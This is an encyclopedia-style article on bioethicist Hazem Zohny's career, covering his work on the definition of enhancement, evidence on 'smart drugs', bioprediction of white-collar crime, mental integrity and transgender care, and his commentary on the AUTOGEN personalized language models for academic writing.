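# Hazem Zohny's career in bioethics and his work on generative AI

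## Education, journalism and early work on human enhancement, to 2017

Hazem Zohny is a bioethicist at the University of Oxford who now works on generative artificial intelligence (AI). Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other material on request, and a large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own. Zohny previously worked on human enhancement, which means changing a person's body or mind to improve it, whether or not the person is ill. His papers on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy, range from a 2014 review of a book about genetic choice to a 2025 commentary on AI replicas of the dead. The two subjects overlapped in 2023, when he wrote a commentary on AUTOGEN, a language model whose makers had presented it as a means of "academic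 enhancement".

Zohny grew up in Egypt, according to his author page at The Conversation. A curriculum vitae on the University of Oxford philosophy pages lists a BA in philosophy and psychology from the University of Sydney (2003–2005), an MSc from the Open University (2010–2012) and a PhD in bioethics from the University of Otago in New Zealand (2014–2017). He took the MSc, on science and society, by distance learning while working as a journalist in Egypt, where he wrote for the Middle East portal of the journal *Nature*. Zohny told the University of Otago that he had a scholarship for a doctorate in Britain but could not get a visa, and that he then came across Otago's Bioethics Centre. The fees also helped, because international doctoral students at Otago paid the local rate. One of his supervisors was John McMillan, the centre's director, who later wrote editorials on generative AI with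 him. Zohny moved to Oxford in December 2017.

### A definition built on well-being

When Zohny began the doctorate, many writers defined enhancement by contrast with treatment, with treatment restoring normal health or function and enhancement going beyond it. Zohny (2016), in *Enhancement as Nothing More than Advantageous Bodily and Mental States*, challenged this distinction with the case of two equally and extremely short people. One is short because a benign brain tumour stunted their growth, the other because their parents were short. If their height makes life equally hard for both, it seems strange to say that one needs treatment while the other can only hope for enhancement.

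Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane had proposed a way around the problem in 2011. Their account is "welfarist" because it is based on well-being. As Hirsch (2025) describes it in *Well-being and enhancement*, an enhancement is a biological or psychological state that raises a person's chances of leading a good life in the relevant circumstances, and a disability is one that lowers them.

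The definition refers to a state, a person and a set of circumstances. The state can be anything about the body or mind, whether above or below what is typical of the species. The person matters because a good life here means one that is good for whoever lives it. As Zohny (2018) explained in *Moral enhancement and the good life*, such a life may contain pleasure, autonomy, friendship or satisfied desires, and it need not be morally admirable. The circumstances matter because a state that helps in one setting can harm in another. Dulled hearing, for example, is a loss in most lives but can benefit someone who has to live with constant noise. Savulescu and his co-authors based the term "chances" on expected value in decision theory, which multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. A state can therefore count as an enhancement even for someone whose life goes badly.

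Some of the results are odd. Mending a broken arm counts as an enhancement. Zohny wrote that a drug that makes a person more likeable would also count, as would even a change that made a person's intestinal gases smell of roses, provided that well-being was likely to improve. A higher IQ that did not improve the person's life would not count.

In *A Defence of the Welfarist Account of Enhancement* (2014), Zohny responded to critics whose objections included that the account uses words far outside their everyday meaning, relies on a contested idea of the good life and neglects other ethical questions. His main reply was that the account only defines enhancement. Whether to permit an enhancement is a separate question, since there may be reasons of justice against a change that is good for the person who undergoes it. He also argued that the main theories of well-being, which locate it in pleasure,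 satisfied desires or a list of objective goods, often have the same implications for what makes a life better, though for different reasons. The account still gives reasons to prioritise therapies such as mending a limb or treating cancer, because they tend to improve well-being more than sharpening normal eyesight does.

Hirsch sees a contradiction here, since a mere definition should not yield reasons for funding one thing over another. That charge seems too strong. On almost any moral view, the fact that a change would do someone good is a reason in its favour, and one can say so without deciding whether to allow the change. Her other complaint is harder to answer. Neither Zohny nor Savulescu and his co-authors commit to a theory of well-being, so the definition is as vague as the ones that relied on "health" and "normal". If well-being depends partly on a person's own attitudes, nobody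 can classify an operation as an enhancement without first asking the person who is to have it.

### Which circumstances count

In *Enhancement, Disability and the Riddle of the Relevant Circumstances* (2016), published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Zohny next asked whether social prejudice belongs among the relevant circumstances mentioned at the end of the definition.

In a homophobic society, a gay man's orientation lowers his chances of a good life if everything that affects those chances is counted, including other people's hostility. By the definition, it is then a disability. If the effects of prejudice are excluded, his orientation does not lower his chances and is not a disability, even though neither he nor his society has changed. Likewise, if a Black person's life in a racist society went better because they had their skin lightened, the procedure would be an enhancement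 only if prejudice counts.

Zohny thought it suspiciously arbitrary to exclude prejudice from the welfarist account by rule and treat it purely as a matter of injustice. The account was supposed to direct attention to whatever helps or harms a person, regardless of boundaries that have no moral weight, and a rule that ignores some harms because of their source adds another such boundary. So he let prejudice count and accepted that the account could then describe a gay person in a homophobic society as disabled. Being gay can be a disadvantage in such a society, he wrote, and it shouldn't be. In his view, the word "disabled" offends here only because people take it to imply deficiency, misfortune or a need for medical attention, none of which the welfarist account implies. How to address the disadvantage is a separate question. For very short people, he mentioned both a biomedical response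 and a society that accommodates them and does not judge them.

This partly answers Schleim's complaint, in *Whose well-being?* (2014), that the 2011 definition describes the individual as changeable and the circumstances as fixed. Schleim cited the *World Happiness Report*, in which six national measures, including income per head, social support and freedom to make life choices, together explained 75.5% of the variation in happiness between countries in 2012. Social reform might therefore do more for well-being than any drug. Zohny's reading allows for such reform, although under the definition only changes to the person count as "enhancement".

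The main objection is that Zohny's definition of "disability" is too broad. Jessica Begon, a philosopher at Durham University, holds that people are disabled when they are restricted in opportunities to which justice entitles them, not merely when they lack an ability that might improve their well-being. Everyone lacks many such abilities, and a government cannot use a category that includes everyone to decide whom to protect or support. Zohny could reply that his account places enhanced and disabled states on a spectrum, so policy can focus on the severe end. But policy would then need a threshold, which his definition does not supply. He also asks readers to strip the word of its connotations, which is easier in a journal than in a clinic or benefits office, where "disabled" already has a settled use.

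### The evidence on "smart drugs"

Between these two papers Zohny published a more empirical one, *The Myth of Cognitive Enhancement Drugs* (2015). Ethicists had argued at length over whether healthy students should take Ritalin (methylphenidate), Adderall (a mixture of amphetamine salts) or modafinil, drugs that doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or narcolepsy. Zohny questioned four assumptions behind much of that debate: that the drugs work in people with normal cognition, that their use is widespread and growing, that they improve cognition specifically and not mood or motivation, and that they raise special ethical questions. He found no consistent evidence of benefit in healthy, well-rested people, according to the Otago Daily Times' *'Smart' drugs not such a clever move*, and he called the data on student use scant and unreliable. He also told the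 newspaper he worried that students who wrongly believe their classmates take the drugs may feel they must take them too.

Other work from those years supports him on both points. Schleim had reviewed twelve large surveys, each with more than a thousand students, and found that estimates of use ranged from 1.7% to 34%, with a median of 6.7%. Some surveys asked about use in the past month and others about lifetime use, and many counted any non-medical use, including use to get high or lose weight. The later meta-analytic paper *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults* still gives a range of 5% to 55% for lifetime use in the United States and Europe, depending on which drugs are included. On whether the drugs work, *Enhancement stimulants* (2013) describes a double-blind trial of Adderall, large enough to detect medium-sized effects, that found no drug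 effect on any of numerous measures of executive function, memory and creativity.

Later trials have mostly supported Zohny's position, with one clear exception. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020) tested 48 healthy men, each of whom took a placebo on one day and one of three stimulants on another. Those in the methylphenidate group studied lists of 72 words. A day later they recalled an average of 20.7 words after 20 mg of the drug, against 14.1 after placebo, and the difference remained significant after correction for the study's 45 statistical tests. However, methylphenidate did not improve their working memory, logical reasoning, processing speed or sustained attention, and modafinil had no significant effect on any measure.

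Remembering a list differs considerably from the work that students and employees hope to do better. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment with a harder task. Forty people were given items of different weights and values and had to pick the most valuable set that would fit in a knapsack of limited capacity. Each participant did this on methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and placebo in separate sessions. The drugs made them try harder, with dextroamphetamine adding 7.2 moves to an average attempt and methylphenidate 6.1. But they did not find the best solution any more often, and the value they packed fell slightly. Each move also achieved less, because their choices had become more random. People who made better than average moves on placebo tended to drop below average on the drugs.

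In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) report the trial that came closest to the situation the ethicists had in mind. Seventy-five students read four short texts and sat a 60-question exam on them the next day. Those who took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying had a mean grade of 6.6 out of ten, those who took it before the exam 7.0, and those who had only placebo 6.4. The differences were not statistically significant. With about 25 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a gain of half a point, so it is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

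Newer evidence also supports Zohny's doubt about the word "cognitive". In *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) analysed brain scans of 5,795 children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. The stimulant group differed in brain networks that govern wakefulness and reward, but showed no significant difference in the attention networks. Five healthy adults showed the same main changes after 40 mg of methylphenidate. Stimulants were associated with better school grades and test scores only in children who had ADHD or slept too little, but with faster reaction times in all groups. The comparison of children is observational and the adult trial is very small, but the results fit the qualification "healthy and non-sleep-deprived" that Zohny had attached to his claim ten years earlier.

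On the welfarist account, helping people remember six or seven more words from a list makes methylphenidate an enhancement only if remembering more tends to make a person's life go better, which none of these trials tested.

### Fair access and human flourishing

While at the University of Otago, Zohny studied electrical, magnetic, genetic and chemical means of altering the brain. He told the university that he was especially interested in distributive justice, and he was concerned about who would get access to cognitive enhancement. He compared it with the internet, saying that people without access find it increasingly difficult to take part in society and that cognitive enhancement could widen the same divide.

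In his doctoral thesis, *How to Think About Enhancement*, Zohny (2017) developed a theory to address this concern. He separated the question of whether a change is good for its user from the question of whether its development and distribution are just. He approached the second question through utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most well-being overall. To connect the two questions, he proposed a Well-Being Impact Fund, which was meant to keep new enhancements from drawing effort away from vital treatments or worsening inequality within and between societies.

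Maximising well-being can conflict with reducing inequality, though. Hirsch recounts a 2011 example in which Savulescu and his co-authors held that a ten-point IQ gain for many people who score between 70 and 80 would add more to overall well-being than the same gain for a few people who score 60. A utilitarian fund would then help the larger group before the worst-off. Egalitarians and utilitarians disagree about whether that is fair, and a definition of enhancement cannot settle that question.

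Zohny's last publication of the period, an invited commentary that his curriculum vitae dates to 2017, responded to a broader attack on the field by Tom Koch, who had argued that mainstream bioethics inherits a competitive, individualistic picture of biology from the nineteenth century. In Koch's view, this explains both the enthusiasm for transhumanism, the project of using technology to move beyond human limits, and the treatment of disability as a lamentable deficiency. Koch favoured a cooperative picture in which society accommodates people's different capacities. Zohny declined to defend bioethics as it stood and agreed that its writers too often leave their idea of human flourishing unstated. But he thought that the choice between the two pictures was a false one and that it overstated how far bioethicists disagree. His own work illustrates this, since in 2016 he defended a broad notion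 of enhancement while allowing that changing society may be the better remedy for a disadvantage.

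## Research at Oxford on crime, moral status and the mind, 2017 to 2024

At Oxford, Zohny began to study tests and treatments that others might want to impose on people, having previously worked on changes that people might want for themselves. His first post, from December 2017, was Research Fellow in Bioprediction and Bioethics. Bioprediction means using biological markers, such as genes or brain scans, to estimate how a person is likely to behave. A University of Oxford profile from that period lists his other interests as moral responsibility, global justice and the use of neurointerventions to prevent crime. A neurointervention is a drug, stimulation or device that acts directly on the brain to change thought, mood or behaviour.

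He later became Senior Research Fellow in Practical Ethics, Neuroscience, and Society, a post that the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics shares with NeuroSec, a group in the university's Department of Psychiatry. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy founded the Centre in 2003, and Japan's Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education supports it. According to the Centre's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024), the foundation's chairman and Oxford's vice-chancellor signed an agreement in February 2024 to establish the Uehiro Oxford Institute from 1 October that year. The institute belongs to the Humanities Division rather than to a single faculty. Zohny is now a Senior Research Fellow there, according to the University of Oxford's list of philosophy staff.

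Savulescu, whose definition of enhancement Zohny had defended while at Otago, held the Uehiro Chair in Practical Ethics and directed the Centre before Roger Crisp took over in August 2022. Savulescu co-wrote all four of the papers below. Brian Earp, a colleague at the Centre who works on moral psychology and the ethics of psychedelic drugs, co-wrote one of them.

Earp is also an associate editor of the Journal of Medical Ethics, where McMillan is editor-in-chief. Zohny's role at the journal's blog is less clear. The BMJ Blogs account "zohnyh" was active by April 2023 and has 43 pages of posts. The ten most recent, from July to November 2024, cover subjects as varied as pig-heart transplants, assisted dying and the rights of biological parents. The site names Owen Schaefer and Kathryn Muyskens as forum editors and gives Zohny no title. He was probably uploading other people's articles, so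 a post under his account is not evidence of his opinions.

MEDLINE, a database of medical research, lists Zohny at Otago on an editorial from January 2023. But Oxford Talks, the university's events listing, gives his affiliation as Oxford and lists him as the host of an ethics seminar there that month and three more by June. Nothing else suggests that he had left Oxford.

### Looking for criminals in the boardroom

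Research on bioprediction has mostly concerned violence, sexual offences and drug use. In *Biomarkers for the Rich and Dangerous*, Zohny, Douglas and Savulescu (2018) argued that it should extend to white-collar crime. They defined white-collar crime by the act, not the offender's social class, as illegal, harmful activity without direct, intentional violence or intrusion into someone's immediate surroundings. Examples include fraud, bribery and illegal dumping. Thomas Douglas is a philosopher at the Centre.

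Existing research on self-control and crime may not apply to white-collar offenders. An influential theory attributes all crime to low self-control, which implies that markers of impulsiveness would identify embezzlers as well as muggers. But the main review supporting the theory included no study of corporate offending. A later study found no link between low self-control and a propensity for corporate crime, and another found that white-collar offenders had better information processing than other offenders.

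The case for widening the research rests on cost and fairness. The authors reported that scholars mostly disagree over whether white-collar crime costs ten or fifty times as much as conventional crime. Their own figures vary more widely. For the United States, they compared losses of $250 billion a year from some white-collar crimes with $4 billion from offences such as burglary and robbery. For Britain, they compared £190 billion a year from fraud with £124 billion from violence, a ratio of only about 1.5. The British figure for violence includes policing, prisons and lost productivity, and the authors acknowledged that the estimates do not use a common measure. Even so, none of these figures seems to justify ignoring white-collar crime.

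The fairness argument is that prediction would harm conventional offenders more than executives. People convicted of conventional crimes are often already poor, homeless or mentally ill, and a biological label could add stigma to those disadvantages. Labels may also cause crime. In one study, offenders whom the court labelled "felon" reoffended at twice the rate of equally guilty people who did not receive the label. A candidate for chief executive who loses a job because of a test has much less to fear. This supports testing executives if anyone is tested, but it could equally support testing nobody.

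Zohny and his co-authors proposed starting with "corporate psychopathy". Corporate psychopaths are callous and manipulative, which can pass for confidence and charm, but they lack the erratic and antisocial behaviour of clinical psychopaths. By some estimates, they make up 3–6% of business managers. A biological test could be especially useful because they may be clever enough to cheat a questionnaire. The authors suggested using it to give such candidates lower priority for some senior posts, or preferably to monitor their decisions more closely, instead of barring them outright.

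Organisations caused the worst harms described in the paper, including the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed some 8,000 people, and Volkswagen's use of software in 11 million cars to cheat emissions tests. The authors conceded that incentives and bureaucratic procedures probably explain institutional crime far better than anyone's biology does, and they set such crime aside to concentrate on powerful individuals. So the harm that motivates the proposal comes largely from wrongdoing it might not prevent. They replied that a manipulative leader can change what a whole organisation regards as normal. That is plausible, but the study they cited to connect corporate psychopathy with crime measured people's acceptance of accounting fraud and insider trading, not whether they had committed either.

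There is also no suitable biomarker. The brain-scan study that the authors described in most detail involved prisoners with all four traits of clinical psychopathy, and they acknowledged that its findings might not apply to executives. Even a good test would produce many false positives because the trait is rare. If 50 of 1,000 candidates were corporate psychopaths and a test correctly classified 90% of people in both groups, it would identify 45 of the psychopaths and wrongly flag 95 other candidates. The authors accepted that some false positives are inevitable but said that a test would be justified only if there were few. Their argument therefore supports doing the research much more strongly than it supports screening anyone.

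### Moral status and mental integrity

*Rethinking Moral Status* (2021), which Zohny edited with Steve Clarke and Savulescu, concerns whose interests matter morally for their own sake, and how much. In everyday morality, ordinary adult humans have full moral status, animals have partial status and machines have none. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, the book is about whether those divisions still hold given beings that blur them, such as cyborgs and chimeras (organisms with cells from more than one species).

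The introduction, which Clarke and Savulescu wrote without Zohny, does discuss AI. In *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), they used AI to challenge the view that full moral status requires membership of a particular species, because a future machine with very sophisticated mental capacities might have a strong claim to full status yet belong to no species. They also listed AI among the inventions that could leave people unable to tell what they owe to a new kind of being, and thought it unlikely that every society would agree not to create such beings.

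Zohny's own work on the boundaries of the mind concerned mental integrity, a proposed protection against interference with one's mind. Several writers want a legal right to it, chiefly because of brain–computer interfaces and deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. In *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (2023), Zohny, Lyreskog, Ilina Singh and Savulescu asked what such a right would protect.

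Nobody has the "mastery" or "full control" over their mental states that some supporters of the right describe. Most thoughts arrive unbidden, and to choose one in advance a person would already have to know its content. Freedom from other people's influence is also unrealistic, since conversation, books and upbringing all shape the mind. Narrowing the right so that it covers only harmful influence does not solve the problem either. Hearing from a loved one that you are a disappointment may be devastating, but you have no right that they never say so.

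The authors treated privacy as a separate matter. In an example they discussed, an extremist group scans a captive's brain to check whether a religious conversion is sincere. They wrote that the scan wrongs the captive but leaves the captive's mental life as whole and coherent as before. In their view, informed consent already covers the moral problem of who may use brain data.

Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno had proposed that an action threatens mental integrity when it involves direct access to neural signals and their manipulation, lacks consent and causes harm. Zohny and his co-authors doubted that directness matters in itself. Magnetic stimulation works through the skull without touching a neuron, so a strict definition of directness would exclude much of the technology. They also described an experiment in which two people told a third how to rotate the blocks in a game like Tetris,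 using a device that stimulated the third person's brain to make them see a flash of light. Although the message did not pass through the receiver's eyes, the receiver still had to judge whether to trust it, because the senders sometimes gave false signals.

They argued that what does matter is whether an intervention bypasses reasoning. A person can assess an argument that the Earth is flat whether they hear it through their ears or through stimulation of the auditory cortex. If stimulation produced the belief directly, they would have no chance to assess it first.

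This brings mental integrity close to autonomy, so the authors also required the intervention to reliably cause alienation, a sense of separation from one's own thoughts, feelings or traits. With this second condition, a person can lose mental integrity without losing autonomy, or the reverse. A patient with Parkinson's disease may knowingly accept alienation because deep brain stimulation lets them pursue more important goals, and so gain autonomy while losing mental integrity. A patient who consents based on poor information loses autonomy but may feel no alienation.

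The second condition excludes the most skilful manipulation. If the implanted belief about the Earth felt entirely natural, its owner would not feel alienated, so by this definition their mental integrity would be intact. The authors could still condemn the manipulation as a violation of autonomy, but many supporters of the right to mental integrity would think the right should cover exactly this case. The evidence for alienation is also uncertain, since researchers disagree about how far deep brain stimulation causes it.

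Later work has not settled on this narrow meaning. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, argued that the right would cover considerably more if the mind extends beyond the brain. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025) found general agreement that the law should protect mental integrity, but no agreement on whether this requires new human rights or new readings of existing ones. If Zohny and his co-authors are right that the term has several incompatible meanings, some of those who agree may mean different things by it.

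### Well-being in the clinic

A patient who accepts alienation in exchange for relief from Parkinson's disease is making a judgement about well-being. Two other papers from these years concern how medicine should handle such judgements.

*Enhancing Gender* (Zohny, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) applies the welfarist account of enhancement to transgender healthcare. This account defines an enhancement as a change that improves a person's chances of a good life. Health systems and insurers usually require a diagnosis before they provide hormones or surgery, which implies that the patient has a disorder. Many transgender people deny that they have one. On the welfarist account, doctors need to ask which change to the person's body, mind or circumstances would help most. They do not have to decide whether gender dysphoria, distress at a mismatch between one's gender and one's sexed body, is a disorder.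 Hormones are an enhancement if the expected relief outweighs the side effects, and for some people talking therapy may be better.

The same approach applies when a patient is autistic and a clinician suspects that autism underlies the wish to transition. Even if it does, transition may still improve the patient's life, and the authors regarded whether it would as an empirical question. They cited studies of surgery in which most patients reported marked improvement, about 20% had no significant benefit and about 2% came to regret it, though some researchers think the last two figures are too low. It was still unknown whether autistic traits change those odds.

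Cases involving prejudice are harder. In Iran, homosexual acts can carry the death penalty but gender transition is tolerated to some extent, and gay people have been pressured to have surgery. By the welfarist definition, an operation that saved a gay man from execution could be an enhancement. Whether to allow it is again a separate question. The authors accepted that justice might require a ban on skin-lightening, but they opposed one on gender-affirming treatment because much dysphoria does not come from prejudice. Once the treatment is available, they would also offer it to people whose distress does come from prejudice, as far as resources allow and with priority for those who would otherwise be worst off.

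Hirsch's complaint that welfarists leave well-being undefined applies here too. The authors replied that severe distress is bad on any theory of well-being and that patients' own ideas of a good life should otherwise guide the decision. This reply works well for severe dysphoria. But for someone who wants hormones for artistic or experimental reasons, the account adds little to the existing "informed consent" model, in which competent adults decide for themselves.

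In *Flourishing, Mental Health Professionals and the Role of Normative Dialogue*, Zohny, Savulescu and colleagues (2024) addressed whether clinicians who rely on patients' own ideas of a good life may also challenge those ideas. They were responding to calls for psychiatry to promote flourishing as well as treat illness. Most people agree that health, friendship and achievement are good, but no theory determines how much health a particular patient should give up for achievement. It is paternalistic for a therapist to impose an answer, but simply providing whatever the patient wants treats the patient as a customer.

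The paper recommends a middle course in which therapists help patients work out what they value but leave the final decision to them. In one version, "values-based practice", the therapist mainly draws out and clarifies those values. In the "liberal rationalist" version, the therapist may also argue for a course of action, as a friend might. The authors called this "normative dialogue", or conversation about what someone ought to do, and Zohny later adapted it to AI consultations.

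Critics say that such methods treat a fair procedure as if it guaranteed a good result, and that therapists should defend an explicit idea of the good life. The authors replied that honest argument may still end in disagreement, and someone then has to decide. They defend patient choice on pragmatic grounds, as one might defend democracy as the least bad form of government, without assuming that autonomy is valuable in itself.

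They illustrated the approach with John, a 40-year-old artist and entrepreneur who has both manic and depressive episodes. He refuses mood stabilisers because he considers his manic periods essential to his creativity and to a full life. A therapist could present the case for medication, but John might then stop coming. They therefore suggested asking him at the outset how much persuasion he is willing to hear, perhaps through a different therapist or a form so that his own therapist does not steer his answer. They offered this as an idea for future trials. Asking might keep some patients in treatment, but those who most need someone to question their choices may be the most likely to decline persuasion, and John's answer could depend on whether he is manic when he gives it.

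## Arguments about AI in scholarship, 2023 and 2024

Zohny began publishing on generative AI in January 2023 with *Ethics of generative AI*, an editorial for the Journal of Medical Ethics that he co-wrote with McMillan and Mike King, McMillan's colleague at Otago. The journal accepted it on 9 January, the day it arrived, and published it on 24 January, about eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

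Zohny later cited the editorial when he listed what LLMs could do for scholars. They could save time on drafting and editing, make it easier for people whose first language is not English to publish, and produce counterarguments while a paper is still in draft. The last use is probably the least risky, because a bad counterargument is less likely than a bad paragraph to end up in print.

### How AUTOGEN worked

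Later that year Sebastian Porsdam Mann, a researcher in bioethics and law, worked with Earp, Savulescu and two others to build LLMs that draft in the manner of a particular scholar. *AUTOGEN* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model already trained on a very large body of text, by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts so that its output moved closer to them. They trained one model on Porsdam Mann's published papers, one on Earp's, one on Savulescu's and a fourth on all three scholars' papers. The team gave the models the titles and abstracts of real or invented papers, had them draft introductions, and compared the drafts informally with those of the original GPT-3.

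The AUTOGEN drafts varied more in quality than GPT-3's, but many were better in format, style, overall quality and new ideas. They also tended to get worse as they got longer. The team mentioned this problem again in their 2024 reply to critics, *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*.

This shows that fine-tuning an LLM on a scholar's papers can improve its drafts in that scholar's eyes. It doesn't establish how large or reliable the improvement is, because the comparison was informal and the team was judging models trained on its own members' writing. GPT-3 was also a weak baseline because it had no special training in following instructions, so part of AUTOGEN's advantage may have come from learning what a paper's introduction looks like. An abstract already contains the thesis and the outline of the argument, so the comparison tested drafting much more than thinking.

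### Zohny's commentary

The American Journal of Bioethics published the paper with a set of short commentaries. In his commentary, *Reimagining scholarship* (2023), Zohny discussed five of the team's worries and argued that at least some of them have answers. He pointed out that users could train an "impersonator" on a famous scholar's papers, or a "bespoke" model on the best papers about a topic, instead of training a model on their own work.

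His argument about consent rested mainly on copyright. The law protects particular expressions but not a style or a way of thinking, so a philosopher can imitate Derek Parfit's rigorous prose without permission. Zohny held that training extracts unprotected ideas and patterns from texts, and that the result could count as "transformative". This would help it qualify as fair use, the American exception that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as teaching and research. He compared an LLM to an author who absorbs many influences. If a model reproduced someone's sentences, he argued, reviewers and plagiarism software could deal with that as they do now.

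American trial courts have since given him partial support. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training an LLM on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but only because the plaintiffs had shown too little harm to the market for their books. He thought plaintiffs with better evidence would often win. A few months earlier, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas had rejected a fair use defence from a company that used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. An impersonator that writes papers in its source's field looks closer to that tool than a general chatbot does.

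Even a clear legal victory would not settle the question of consent, because people can have good reasons to object to things that are legal. The comparison with influence also leaves out scale. A student of Parfit's work takes years to absorb his methods and may come to disagree with him, whereas an impersonator could supply Parfit-like papers to anyone who asked. Scholars publish so that others will use their ideas, which counts in Zohny's favour, but they expect credit.

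Zohny next discussed the Matthew effect, the tendency of people who already have recognition or output to gain more of it. A professor with two hundred papers can train a better AUTOGEN than a doctoral student with two, and can then publish even faster. Zohny proposed that junior researchers train models on leading scholars' publicly available work, perhaps alongside a model of their own. The AUTOGEN team liked this proposal and connected it with a point another commentator, Varma, had made about people whose impairments have kept them out of academia. Such a person could begin with a model trained on a supervisor's papers and add their own writing over time. But the team specified that this should happen "with permission", a condition Zohny had not set.

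If senior scholars decide who may train on their work, the students of well-known supervisors will benefit most, which is itself a Matthew effect. Without that condition, the plan would let more people produce polished prose, but it would not spread reputation. Once everyone's prose is polished, busy readers may rely even more on the author's name.

The AUTOGEN team had also feared that LLMs would make scholars write alike. Zohny thought this might be worth accepting, because academic prose is notoriously hard to read and applied ethics in particular would benefit from a uniform, clear and direct style. He added that readers could restore the variety themselves by having an LLM recast a paper as a dialogue or a short story, or stage a debate between several papers' authors. The team called this perhaps his most important insight. They tried it on his commentary, asking one LLM to explain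 it to a five-year-old and another to turn it into flash cards.

Recasting a paper gives readers more ways to understand its argument without adding new ones. Erler (2023), in *Publish with AUTOGEN or Perish*, was more worried about uniform thinking than uniform style. A few companies supply most of the models, so thousands of researchers under pressure to publish quickly may get the same topic suggestions. Zohny's defence of plain prose does not resolve this concern, although he listed "excessive convergence of ideas" among the risks at the end of his commentary. Erler also compared relying on AI summaries to reading only abstracts, which can leave a researcher with a mistaken idea of a paper's content.

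Zohny considered copied sentences a manageable form of plagiarism because journals already screen for them. He was more concerned about "semantic plagiarism", in which someone restates another person's ideas without citing them. LLMs make this easy, but he thought they could also help prevent it. One writing assistant already suggested relevant journal articles for any passage a user highlighted, and later tools might add citations automatically.

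Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, describe a case that tests this remedy. A scholar asks an LLM for a paragraph and receives one that closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by "Smith", which the scholar has never read. If the scholar discloses using the LLM, they no longer take credit for an idea that was not theirs, but Smith still gets none. Readers also miss the later criticism of Smith's paper, so old mistakes may return. It is also hard to tell whether Smith influenced the model, since it might have produced the same idea by chance. A tool like the one Zohny described would help more than disclosure here, because it could find Smith's paper whether or not the model had drawn on it. Earp and colleagues suggest similar checks, but these are likely to work worst for obscure papers, whose authors lose the most when they are not credited.

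### Faster discovery or better jobs

The last part of the commentary concerns instrumentalization and alienation, the fear that LLMs will reduce scholars to operators with no creative part in their own work. Zohny thought this fear might be premature, because the LLMs of 2023 could not produce publishable academic writing "without substantial human help". But he also considered an extreme future in which scholars, like assembly-line workers, monitor prompts written by other LLMs and supervise fragments of projects they do not understand.

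He admitted that this sounds deeply unappealing. Still, assembly lines bring efficiency and consistent quality, and he suggested that society may have to choose between faster discovery and interesting, rewarding jobs for scholars. Duller work might even be a sign of progress if it came about because machines were advancing the field better than scholars could. He made an exception for institutions that adopt LLMs only to cut costs and accept worse work as a result.

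His premise about human help quickly became dated. Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, reports that some people now each send *Bioethics*, the journal he edits, two or three article-length manuscripts a week on a wide range of topics. Nobody can give each manuscript much attention at that pace, though he does not say how many are good enough to publish. Some AI-written papers still need a lot of direction. An AI system composed *Artificial Organisations* (2026) about itself, and the paper's human authors guided it through about 500 separate composition projects, correcting errors and choosing which ideas to pursue. In mathematics the premise is out of date, since AI now solves major open problems.

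Mathematics also offers a reason to question the trade-off. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that the point of the field is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof arose because people also wanted a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

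Zohny weighed discoveries against the satisfaction of the people who make them. If Thurston was right, that trade-off omits another loss, because Zohny's assembly-line scholars also fail to understand what they produce, which harms the field as well as them. This weakens the case for the assembly line more in bioethics, Zohny's own discipline, than in much of medicine. Patients benefit from a drug that works even if no researcher can fully explain why, but a moral argument does much less good if nobody has thought it through, because its purpose is to give people reasons they can assess.

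### The other critics and co-creation

The AUTOGEN team answered most of their critics with the idea of co-creation, in which a person directs the model, checks and edits what it produces, and takes responsibility for the result. They accepted that LLMs often get facts wrong, that a personalized LLM will probably reproduce its author's blind spots, and that faster writing is likely to increase the pressure to publish. They suggested that scholars could use the time saved to work a four-day week, but that only radical changes to funding and evaluation would properly relieve the pressure.

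Laacke and Gauckler doubted that LLMs could summarise an argument adequately, let alone do the critical and reflective work of ethics. The team's reply included a summary of their commentary written by Claude 2, Anthropic's LLM, which fairly answers the doubt about summaries. Laacke and Gauckler had also written that LLMs cannot take in the perspectives of the people a moral problem affects. The team cited studies in which LLMs combined differing opinions into consensus statements and produced text that readers judged at least as empathic as human writing. But a model can produce empathic text without anyone having consulted the people affected.

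Ostertag argued that an LLM's text has no meaning in the ordinary sense because nobody intends to communicate anything by it, yet readers trust it as if somebody did. The team replied that words can have a literal meaning apart from anyone's intention, and that LLMs learn from text that people meant. Their main answer was that an editor who checks a draft and approves it, even without changing a word, adopts it as their own statement. This answer works when the editor does check, but readers cannot see whether that has happened, so Ostertag's concern about misplaced trust remains.

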